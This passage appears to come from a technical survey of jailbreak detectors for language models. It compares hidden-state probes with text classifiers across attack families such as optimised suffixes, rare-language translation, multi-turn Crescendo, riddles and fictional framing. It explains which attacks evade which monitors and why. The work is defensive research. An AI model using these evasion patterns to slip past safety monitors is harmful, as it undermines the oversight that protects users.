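Detector A has the higher overall TPR, but it misses 98% of attacks that translate a request into a rare language. Averaging the TPRs of the four attack families, instead of pooling the attacks, lowers A's result to 69% but doesn't show which family it misses. Attackers copy methods that work, so a method that accounts for 5% of a test set could soon account for most real attacks.

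### Twelve families of published attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection separately for twelve families. The table shows their results for MTK, the detector that ranks reference prompts by similarity. They used real users' prompts to set its thresholds for a target FPR of 5%, and the actual rates ranged from 3.2% to 5.4%. Each cell gives the TPR, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

| Attack family | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
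|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus optimised suffix) | 11% (0.94) | 0.2% (0.92) | 100% (0.98) | 3% (0.85) |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 3% (0.90) | 75% (0.98) | 69% (0.96) | 11% (0.87) |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 94% (0.97) | 96% (0.98) | 11% (0.93) | 74% (0.96) |
| nanoGCG (optimised suffix) | 43% (0.91) | 95% (0.99) | 88% (0.98) | 92% (0.99) |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58% (0.92) | 86% (0.96) | 12% (0.93) | 79% (0.96) |
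| IJP (jailbreaks found in the wild) | 96% (0.98) | 94% (0.98) | 94% (0.99) | 73% (0.94) |
| JailJudge (from a benchmark) | 55% (0.90) | 88% (0.98) | 55% (0.92) | 51% (0.92) |
| PAIR (rewritten by a language model) | 77% (0.94) | 83% (0.96) | 91% (0.98) | 73% (0.94) |
| TAP (rewritten by a language model) | 80% (0.94) | 92% (0.98) | 82% (0.96) | 82% (0.95) |
| PAP (persuasion, written by GPT-3.5) | 74% (0.95) | 68% (0.95) | 37% (0.91) | 53% (0.87) |
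| PAP (written by GPT-4) | 68% (0.95) | 73% (0.96) | 59% (0.94) | 48% (0.87) |
| PAP (written by Llama-2) | 24% (0.92) | 41% (0.92) | 32% (0.86) | 27% (0.85) |

On Llama-3, MTK scores a random SAA prompt above a random harmless prompt 92% of the time, yet it caught only one of 500 SAA prompts at the strict threshold. The attacks it misses also depend on the guarded model. It caught most AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts with Llama-3 but few with Mistral, where it caught every SAA prompt. The PAP results are less precise than the rest because each PAP family has only 19 to 44 prompts.

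The researchers tested the effect of the SAA suffix by putting 850 different harmful requests into SAA templates, with and without the suffix. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the suffix and 96.9% of those without it. On Llama-2, the figures were 11.2% and 93.5%. Removing the suffix made little difference on Vicuna, where MTK still caught only 6.7%.

At a target FPR of 1%, SAA evaded almost every detector that used the model's internals. MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral fell from 100% to 0.2%, and GradSafe's on Llama-2 fell from 81% to zero. Across all four internal detectors and four models, the only detection rate above 0.4% was GradSafe's 9.8% on Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues don't report separate results for the other attack families at 1% FPR, only an average that includes SAA. For MTK on Llama-3, that average is 17%, or 19% when SAA is excluded and only the other eleven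 families are counted.

The pattern extends beyond MTK and SAA. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a family, and Zulu met these criteria in eight of them.

### Missing information or a detector that doesn't use it

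The detector may miss these attacks because they make the hidden states look like those of harmless prompts, in which case no detector that uses hidden states could tell the difference. The other explanation is that the hidden states do differ, but the detector relies on the wrong tokens, layers, directions or training examples.

If the hidden states lack the information needed to distinguish the missed attacks from harmless prompts, redesigning the detector or training it more should catch extra attacks only by flagging extra harmless prompts. If they contain that information, a different detector should recover many of the missed attacks from the same hidden states at a similar FPR. Recovering them would show that the hidden states contain useful information, but failing to do so wouldn't rule it out, because a better detector might still succeed.

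When a jailbreak works, the model's hidden states probably contain some representation of the request, because the model needs one to answer it. But the model may not represent the request as harmful, or may form the representation only after it starts answering.

HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, meaning that the harmless prompt had a stronger refusal signal than the SAA prompt in 91% of pairs. SAA prompts therefore differed consistently from harmless ones, but HiddenDetect couldn't use this difference because it treats a stronger refusal signal as evidence of a jailbreak. This result fits the hypothesis in *HARC* that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal.

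### Changing the reference prompts

MTK allows a more direct test because its reference prompts can be changed without changing the guarded model or its hidden states. Of MTK's 800 malicious references, 600 come from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these 600 with 200 prompts that were built like SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5%.

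Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, then the average TPR for the other eleven families. The results are averages over three reference sets.

| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4%, 61% | 0.2%, 79% | 44%, 47% | 1%, 56% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0%, 56% | 0.2%, 79% | 36%, 42% | 1%, 56% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 71%, 56% | 100%, 73% | 32%, 10% | 100%, 49% |

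On three of the models, the SAA-like references greatly increased detection of SAA, but the ordinary replacements did not. The hidden states evidently contained the information needed to detect SAA, at least at an FPR of 5%.

MTK's use of average ranks helps explain the gain. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, fewer malicious references ranked ahead of the nearest harmless ones for SAA prompts than for harmless prompts, so by this measure the SAA prompts looked more harmless. If all 200 SAA-like references rank ahead of the nearest harmless one, the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references rises from as little as 5.5 to 205.5, which is easy to recognise as abnormal.

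However, MTK may now be detecting the format of SAA and not the harmful request inside it, in which case a new template could evade it again. Compared with the control, the change also reduced average detection of the other attack families by 6 points on Llama-3, 7 on Vicuna and 32 on Mistral, but not on Llama-2. SAA detection didn't improve on Mistral. The new references may have changed the scores of harmless prompts and therefore the threshold, but the experiment doesn't establish why the results on Mistral were so different.

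Even random changes to the reference set can greatly affect detection. When the researchers redrew only the reference set for Mistral, keeping the test prompts and the forest fixed, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK's full released evaluation with 50 random seeds. Mistral's median SAA detection was 30%, compared with 100% for the released seed. The released seed gave the highest average AUROC of all the runs for three of the four models, and the second highest for the fourth. Results from a single reference set can therefore overstate performance, whatever the reason for choosing it.

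### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini on prompts under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on very long prompts that were mostly ordinary code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks included a harmful request about hacking before, after or between blocks of code. The researchers also tested conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and harmless conversations about security.

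| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
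| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention in training, maxima in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |

The results for long prompts strongly favour the second explanation. An ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but the same design missed only 1.3% when its training data included long prompts. Its FPR on long harmless prompts rose from zero to 1.2%, which is too small an increase to explain the drop in missed attacks. The training changed only the probe, so the hidden states must already have contained the information needed to detect these attacks.

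Two designs achieved most of this improvement without training on long prompts: the rolling-window probe and one from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. The designs in the bottom three rows also missed few or no long attacks, but they flagged 14% to 82% of long harmless prompts, so their low miss rates are poor evidence of better detection.

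An FPR of 1.2% is still twelve times a target of 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues' earlier weighting penalised missed attacks less, which led to stricter thresholds. With that weighting, the rolling-window design flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts and missed 10% of long attacks, while the AlphaEvolve design flagged 0.25% and missed 30%. The two designs had looked almost equally good at looser thresholds.

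### Conversations that gradually become harmful

None of the designs handled multi-turn attacks well. The two that missed the fewest flagged more than 70% of harmless conversations about security, and the rest missed at least a fifth of the attacks. The false positive rates are imprecise. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the rolling-window probe's false positive rate of 11.5% would represent seven conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

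The probes may miss multi-turn attacks partly because the training set contained only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified conversations from their text, missed only 14% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. The text therefore contained some evidence of harm, but the layer used by the probes may not have represented that evidence in a usable form.

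There is some evidence that a conversation's history weakens the signal of harm. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers. One example begins with Finland's defences in the Winter War and ends with how Finnish soldiers made petrol bombs.

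Small neural-network probes were trained on single questions and answers, using the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and of a version with circuit breakers. The probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. This figure probably overstates their accuracy, because the data were split by token, so tokens from the same answer could be in both the training and test sets.

They then took the final harmful answer from each of five successful attacks and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. The probes generally scored the same answer's tokens as less harmful when more turns preceded them. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the sharpest drop. Putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the effect depends on the content of the history and not on the markers that separate the turns.

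This could be because the information is absent or much weaker. But the probes had seen no multi-turn conversations in training, so they may have learned features of harmful answers that appear only without a long history. Multi-turn attacks are still the least settled case, and a better test would be to train a probe on many Crescendo attacks and similar harmless conversations.

### What the last token leaves out

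A detector can also miss a request because it examines only one token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token in three open models, using plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested the probes on harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates and measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a Python process.

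| Model | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught by last-token probe | Its FPR on XSTest | Jailbreaks caught by trajectory model | Its FPR on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed 13% to 36% of the jailbreaks even at the default threshold of 0.5, which is far from strict. Increasing the probes' width from 64 to 1,024 didn't reliably help. Detection rose from 72% to 78% on Llama but fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3.

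Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens, and could find the original request word for word in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, at least one token of the request scored above 0.5. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the last token's score averaged 0.174.

A high score on an early token is weak evidence of harm, so it doesn't show that the probe recognised the harm and that the signal was then lost by the last token. Every XSTest prompt also had a token above 0.5, and on Llama the highest score per prompt also averaged 0.998. Flagging every prompt with a token above 0.5 would catch every jailbreak in the test, but it would also flag every XSTest prompt.

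The trajectory model provides better evidence. It reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers, *z*, and compares the whole sequence with two hidden Markov models, which describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. Doda fitted one to plain harmful requests and one to harmless requests. For a prompt of *T* tokens, the score is:

*S = [log p(z₁, …, z_T | harmful model) − log p(z₁, …, z_T | harmless model)] / T*

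A higher score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. The trajectory model recovered 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed, while flagging less than half as many XSTest prompts. This favours the explanation that the information was present but unused.

The geometry of the hidden states also supports this. Doda computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak. The dimensions that the last-token probe used contained only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length, little more than the 1.6% expected for a random direction if hidden states have 4,096 numbers. The dimensions that the trajectory model used contained 11.5% to 33.7%.

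An FPR of 6% to 15% is still far too high for most services, even allowing for the difficulty of XSTest. Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and doesn't report a detection rate at a strict FPR on ordinary traffic. The tests also had no harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, so the model may partly be detecting the templates rather than the harmful requests.

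A probe's training data can determine what it detects. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same data sets, but caught between 0% and 43% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two probes caught 29% of the HarmBench requests and 42% of the AdvBench requests. Doda's probe for the same model, which used different training data and possibly a different layer, caught at least 96% and 99%. The model's hidden states therefore contained information about these requests that the first probes didn't use.

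Wang, Wei and colleagues also removed the harm from harmful requests while keeping the phrasing, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. Their probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When a language model reworded the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned much more about phrasing than about harm.

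The layer a probe reads also affects what it learns to detect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an early-layer probe that largely detected topic. It separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.87, but harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. A middle-layer probe reached 0.93 on the harmful-versus-harmless task.

### Harmful aims concealed by their framing

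Some jailbreaks use fluent, plausible text with no strange suffix or obvious template. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal from its framing. For instance, someone who wants to cheat in an online exam might ask for a film scene in which one student explains the method to another.

One theory of how jailbreaks use framing treats the choice between answering and refusing as a weighted sum. The goal of the request sets the benefits and penalties of answering, and the framing sets the weight of each. Suppose that an answer is worth 4 for usefulness and −6 for harm, and the model answers if the total is above zero. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a fictional framing changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 2 and the model answers. The theory is not a measurement of what happens inside a model.

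The FrameShield detector tries to separate a prompt's framing from its goal. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write prompts with the same goal in different framings, and others with different goals in the same framing. They trained two small networks on a model's hidden states, one to give similar vectors for prompts with the same goal and the other for prompts with the same framing. The separation is only partial. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explained 18%.

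FrameShield compares a new prompt's framing vector with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales the vectors so that each direction has equal variance, removes the directions that accounted for 80% of the variance before rescaling, and uses the squared length of the remainder as the score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the harmless prompts' scores, which corresponds to a target FPR of 5%.

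Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1, not the TPR at a fixed FPR. On Llama-3-8B, FrameShield had an accuracy of 82% and an F1 of 0.79, compared with 75% and 0.75 for JBShield. If half of the test prompts were harmless, these figures imply that FrameShield caught about 68% of jailbreaks at an FPR of about 4%, while JBShield caught about 75% at an FPR of about 25%. On Llama-2-7B, the same version of FrameShield had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.70, which would imply an FPR of about 82% under the same assumption. A version that chose its layer using labelled examples had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.79 on that model.

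In a second comparison, on jailbreaks from PAIR, the figures can't all come from the same mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. JBShield's 77% accuracy and F1 of 0.86 on Llama-3-8B require roughly two thirds or more of the test cases to be jailbreaks, while FrameShield's 96% and 0.86 require about four fifths or more to be harmless. FrameShield's apparent 19-point advantage in accuracy is therefore not a fair measure of which detector is better.

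The better results suggest that hidden states contain usable information about framing, but they don't show that FrameShield can recognise a concealed harmful goal, since a novelist and an attacker may use the same framing. The researchers' benchmark includes harmless goals in fictional settings, such as a film script about protecting creative work from piracy. The paper doesn't separately report the false positive rate on those prompts, which would show how often FrameShield mistakes harmless fiction for an attack.

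## Hidden-state detectors and text classifiers compared

A provider that finds gaps in a hidden-state detector could use a text classifier instead. Whether that would help depends on which attacks the classifier catches at the same false positive rate and how much it costs to run. Few good comparisons exist, especially with classifiers that judge a model's answers.

### What each detector can see

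| Detector | What it can use | When it can give a score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Words of the prompt | Before the answer |
| Output filter | Words of the answer | As the answer appears |
| Exchange classifier | Words of the prompt and answer | Before the answer and as it appears |
| Probe on the prompt | Hidden states for the prompt | Before the answer |
| Streaming probe | Hidden states for the prompt and answer | Before the answer and as it appears |

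Riddles, like code words, can defeat an output filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues in the prompt point to hydrogen and salt, and the answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid without naming any chemical. An exchange classifier reads the clues along with the answer, and a probe reads the hidden states of the model, which must have solved at least part of the riddle to answer it.

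Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that scatters the request and obscures the answer, and to 49% under another such attack. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic then tested an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together. Outside testers tried to write jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against a system with a prompt classifier and a separate output filter, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but if the systems were equally strong, testers would still find two or fewer against the exchange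 classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, which makes the comparison less certain. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

Some text classifiers resemble probes because they also apply a linear formula to hidden states. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters that processes the prompt and answer, plus a linear classifier that turns its final hidden states into a score. HaloGuard is still an exchange classifier because it uses the separate model's hidden states rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. It scores every token of the answer in one pass, so probes aren't the only detectors that can, with little compute, score an answer as it is generated.

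### Do hidden states reveal more than the text?

The main argument for hidden-state detectors is that the guarded model has to interpret a request before it can answer. It is also usually much larger than any classifier a provider could afford to run on all its traffic, so it may interpret a disguised request better.

The model computes its hidden states from the text and its own fixed parameters. A probe therefore has information about the prompt that an output filter lacks, but no more information about the conversation than an exchange classifier has. Any advantage over an exchange classifier must come from the guarded model's processing of the text, or from signs of how that model is about to respond.

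The weak premise is that a small detector can use whatever the hidden states contain. Suppose that an attacker may or may not tell the model to swap the words "poison" and "cake". A request for a recipe is harmful if it mentions poison and there is no swap, or if it mentions cake and there is one. Let *a* be 1 if the request says "poison" and 0 if it says "cake", and let *c* be 1 if there is a swap and 0 if there isn't. If the hidden state records only these two facts, a linear probe's score is:

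*s = w₁a + w₂c + b*

The two harmful cases have scores of *w₁* + *b* and *w₂* + *b*. The two harmless ones have scores of *b* and *w₁* + *w₂* + *b*. Both pairs add up to *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b*, so no threshold can put both harmful cases above both harmless ones. The hidden state contains everything needed to classify the request, but a linear probe can't classify it correctly unless the model has already combined the two facts in the layer that the probe uses.

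Probes miss many harmful answers that show few outward signs. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tested detectors on 508 harmful answers for which the model's written reasoning looked safe. At a false positive rate of 5%, a static probe caught 38.4% of them. A classifier that followed the probe's scores over time caught 42.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested the argument more directly in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They used 15 open models and 2,248 prompts, each a reworded version of a harmful or harmless request. Some of the harmful prompts used slang or included a respectable-sounding justification, and some of the harmless ones sounded violent. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself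 refused, typically 4.5%.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Text classifier using word counts | 23.9% |
| Linear text classifier using sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Neural-network text classifier using sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters | 39.5% |
| Linear probe at the last token of the request | 31.5% |
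| Neural-network probe at the last token of the request | 36.0% |
| Latent Guard at the last token of the request | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard at the last token before the answer | 43.9% |

(The figures are medians over the models. A sentence embedding is a vector that a small language model produces to summarise a text. Latent Guard compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts.)

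The probes at the end of the request did about as well as classifiers that used a small embedding model and were trained on the same examples, even though the probes used hidden states from models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their one clear advantage was in recognising harmful requests with respectable-sounding justifications. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, the linear probe did this better than its text counterpart on all 15 models.

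The best result in the table comes from the last token before the answer, where the hidden states are closely tied to what the model is about to do. To measure this tie, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A, B) be the AUROC with which A's scores predict A's refusals on these prompts. The statistic is:

*Π = π(A, B) + π(B, A) − 1*

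A text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model it guards. If it predicts model A's refusals well, it must predict model B's equally badly, so its Π is 0. Latent Guard's Π was 0.42 at the last token before the answer, while detectors at the end of the request had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15. Every detector with a Π of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. The others caught at most 3 points more.

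This complicates the argument, because such detectors may share HiddenDetect's weakness against jailbreaks that suppress refusal. In one example, a prompt presented a request about false invoices as fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained the techniques, and neither Llama Guard 3 nor any of the three hidden-state detectors shown flagged the prompt.

The test covered only fairly simple detectors at two token positions, not the attention probes and streaming probes that companies have developed. Each threshold depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts. The researchers also identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, which missed many. When they checked 135 harmful requests that the models had supposedly answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. The missed refusals can affect the comparison with text classifiers only through the choice of false positive rate.

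### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison tests both detectors on the same harmless cases and the same attacks, at matching realised false positive rates. The detectors should also have had similar training, because a probe trained on the test's own definition of harm has an advantage over a classifier built for a different policy.

The comparison also depends on when each detector flags an attack. Suppose a probe flags 70 of 100 attacks from the prompt alone, while an output filter flags 85, but catches 30 of those only after the model has written the harmful part of the answer. If the provider displays the answer as the model writes it, the probe stops 70 attacks in time and the filter stops 55. The filter can stop all 85 if the provider holds back each answer until the check is complete, but then every user has to wait.

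We learn little about output filters by comparing a probe with a prompt classifier, because an attack may look harmless in the prompt and obvious in the answer, or the reverse. Comparing a streaming probe with an exchange classifier is fairer, since both can use the whole conversation and update their scores as it continues.

### Anthropic's test on whole exchanges

Anthropic compared a probe that used all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two exchange classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested all three on the same 7,000 or so weapons-related exchanges they had used to test probe designs, and again set every threshold so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would be refused.

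Attacks succeeded less often against the probe than against the smaller classifier, and only slightly more often than against the Haiku classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone. The test used the same attacks, harmless conversations and scoring rule for every detector. The attacks came from testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers.

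But the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the classifiers did, so their false positive rates matched only for WildChat's mix of users. A provider with many scientist customers might need to raise the probe's threshold, which would make it miss more attacks. The researchers also truncated the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and nobody had designed the attacks to evade the probe.

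### The missing comparison with output filters

The Anthropic test does not show how a probe compares with a filter that reads only the answer. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to make this comparison soundly with both methods held to the same strict false positive rate. The closest comparisons report other measures and use classifiers that judge the answer together with the prompt.

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had ten open models answer prompts from safety benchmarks and used another language model to label the answers. This is more realistic than the usual test, which uses text that the guarded model didn't write. Their detector, Kelp, keeps a running memory of the guarded model's hidden states and updates its score with each token. On answers to the WildGuard prompts, its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for RoBERTa, a small text classifier, and 0.48 for Llama Guard 3.

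RoBERTa is a more informative comparison than Llama Guard 3, whose low score could largely result from using its own definition of harm. Three earlier detectors that use the guarded model's hidden states all did worse than RoBERTa, with F1 values between 0.24 and 0.69. Access to hidden states therefore didn't guarantee an advantage, and much of Kelp's success must come from its design and training. These F1 values don't show which detector would be best at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

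*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 82.7% for a probe on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, against 84.4% for the text classifier WildGuard and 86.7% for another, MD-Judge. The text classifiers' figures come from another paper, so the comparison doesn't use matched false positive rates. If half of the test cases were harmful, the probe's precision of 84.1% and true positive rate of 81.4% would imply a false positive rate of about 15%, roughly 150 times a target of 0.1%.

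*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that a probe on the first few tokens of an answer caught attacks that Llama Guard 3 missed entirely. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that the empirical results were not supported because of errors in the evaluation code.

Anthropic's earlier work, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, can't fill the gap either, because it tested only detectors that judge prompts. The researchers also chose about 2,500 of the test attacks because an output classifier had flagged the resulting answers as harmful. This left out attacks that the classifier missed, so a comparison on this set would overstate how well a similar output filter performs.

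### Google DeepMind's test on prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They instructed the Gemini models to classify each prompt. The probe they selected had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but a lower one than the smaller Flash Lite.

| Measure | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Flash Lite |
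|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% |
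| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% |

Kramár and colleagues report wide error bars that overlap for most detectors and settings, and they advise caution about the ranking by weighted error. The 0.6-point difference between the selected probe and Flash is therefore weak evidence that Flash is better.

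The selected probe and Flash Lite both flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but the probe missed far fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks. It also flagged about a quarter as many harmless security questions. AlphaEvolve's probe and Pro had similar false positive rates on ordinary short prompts. The probe missed fewer short attacks, long attacks and attacks disguised as stories, while Pro missed fewer multi-turn attacks. The probe's higher weighted error probably comes mainly from its false alarms on long prompts.

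The probes were trained on labelled examples of cyberattack requests and similar harmless questions, whereas the Gemini models had no special training for the task. Fine-tuning might have made the text classifiers stronger.

### High-stakes conversations

In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with text classifiers based on Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave some of these models only instructions and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic conversations they used to train the probes. The test conversations came from six other datasets, including medical notes and requests written to provoke harmful answers.

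The best probes and the medium-sized text classifiers had comparable average AUROCs, above 0.91. At an FPR of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best text classifier caught 55%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was only prompted had a lower AUROC than the probes but caught more of these conversations at the same FPR. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the text classifiers could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

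Adding some examples from the test collections to the training data raised the probes' AUROC above that of the instructed 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so this doesn't show that probes benefit more from them than those classifiers would.

The best probe made some superficial mistakes. It classified a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its decision when the researchers removed "emergency". It also gave a lower score when a request for help with harassment came after one for a travel plan. A text classifier can make similar mistakes, so these examples don't show which kind is more reliable. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether access to hidden states has any benefit besides needing less computation.

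### What each detector costs

The difference in cost is much clearer. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in a hidden state. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the cost for a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state:

*probe on every layer: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377 thousand operations per token*

A language model also needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs:

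*text classifier: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token*

The text classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. A guarded model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, to which the text classifier would add 15% and the probe 0.0007%. McKenzie and colleagues estimate a larger ratio, about a million to one, between the larger text classifiers and their single-layer probe.

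This arithmetic leaves out data movement and attention over long texts, so it doesn't translate directly into time. Kelp has 20 million parameters and should add at most about 0.25% to the operations of an 8-billion-parameter model. In a test by Li and colleagues, it increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens by 1.9%, from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. This delay is small, but several times what the operation count would suggest.

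In Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated how large a text classifier has to be to match a probe. They trained text classifiers of several sizes, and probes on the largest model, to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They averaged the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

| Detector | Approximate extra cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Result |
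|---|---|---|
| Probe using the mean over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest text classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe using a moving average | 0.1% | Between text classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a text classifier that costs 25% |

(Some of the costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.)

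The detector in the bottom row uses a retrained copy of the guarded model's final layer, which takes the original model's hidden states as input. It is also a hidden-state detector, but far more powerful than a linear probe. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement.

On data like the training examples, the retrained layer made errors similar to those of much smaller text classifiers, but it far outperformed them on unfamiliar attacks. This gives some support to the idea that a large model's earlier processing is useful. The researchers suggest that the layer generalised better because it was part of a larger model.

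The study may underestimate small text classifiers, which were trained on less data than a provider would normally use for a model that has to run on little compute. Its harmless prompts also included many borderline requests, so the false positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. The study suggests that a text classifier using 25% as much compute as the guarded model would catch more jailbreaks than a linear probe. If the provider could spare only 1% for the classifier, the probe would probably be the better choice.

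### When scores bunch at 0 and 1

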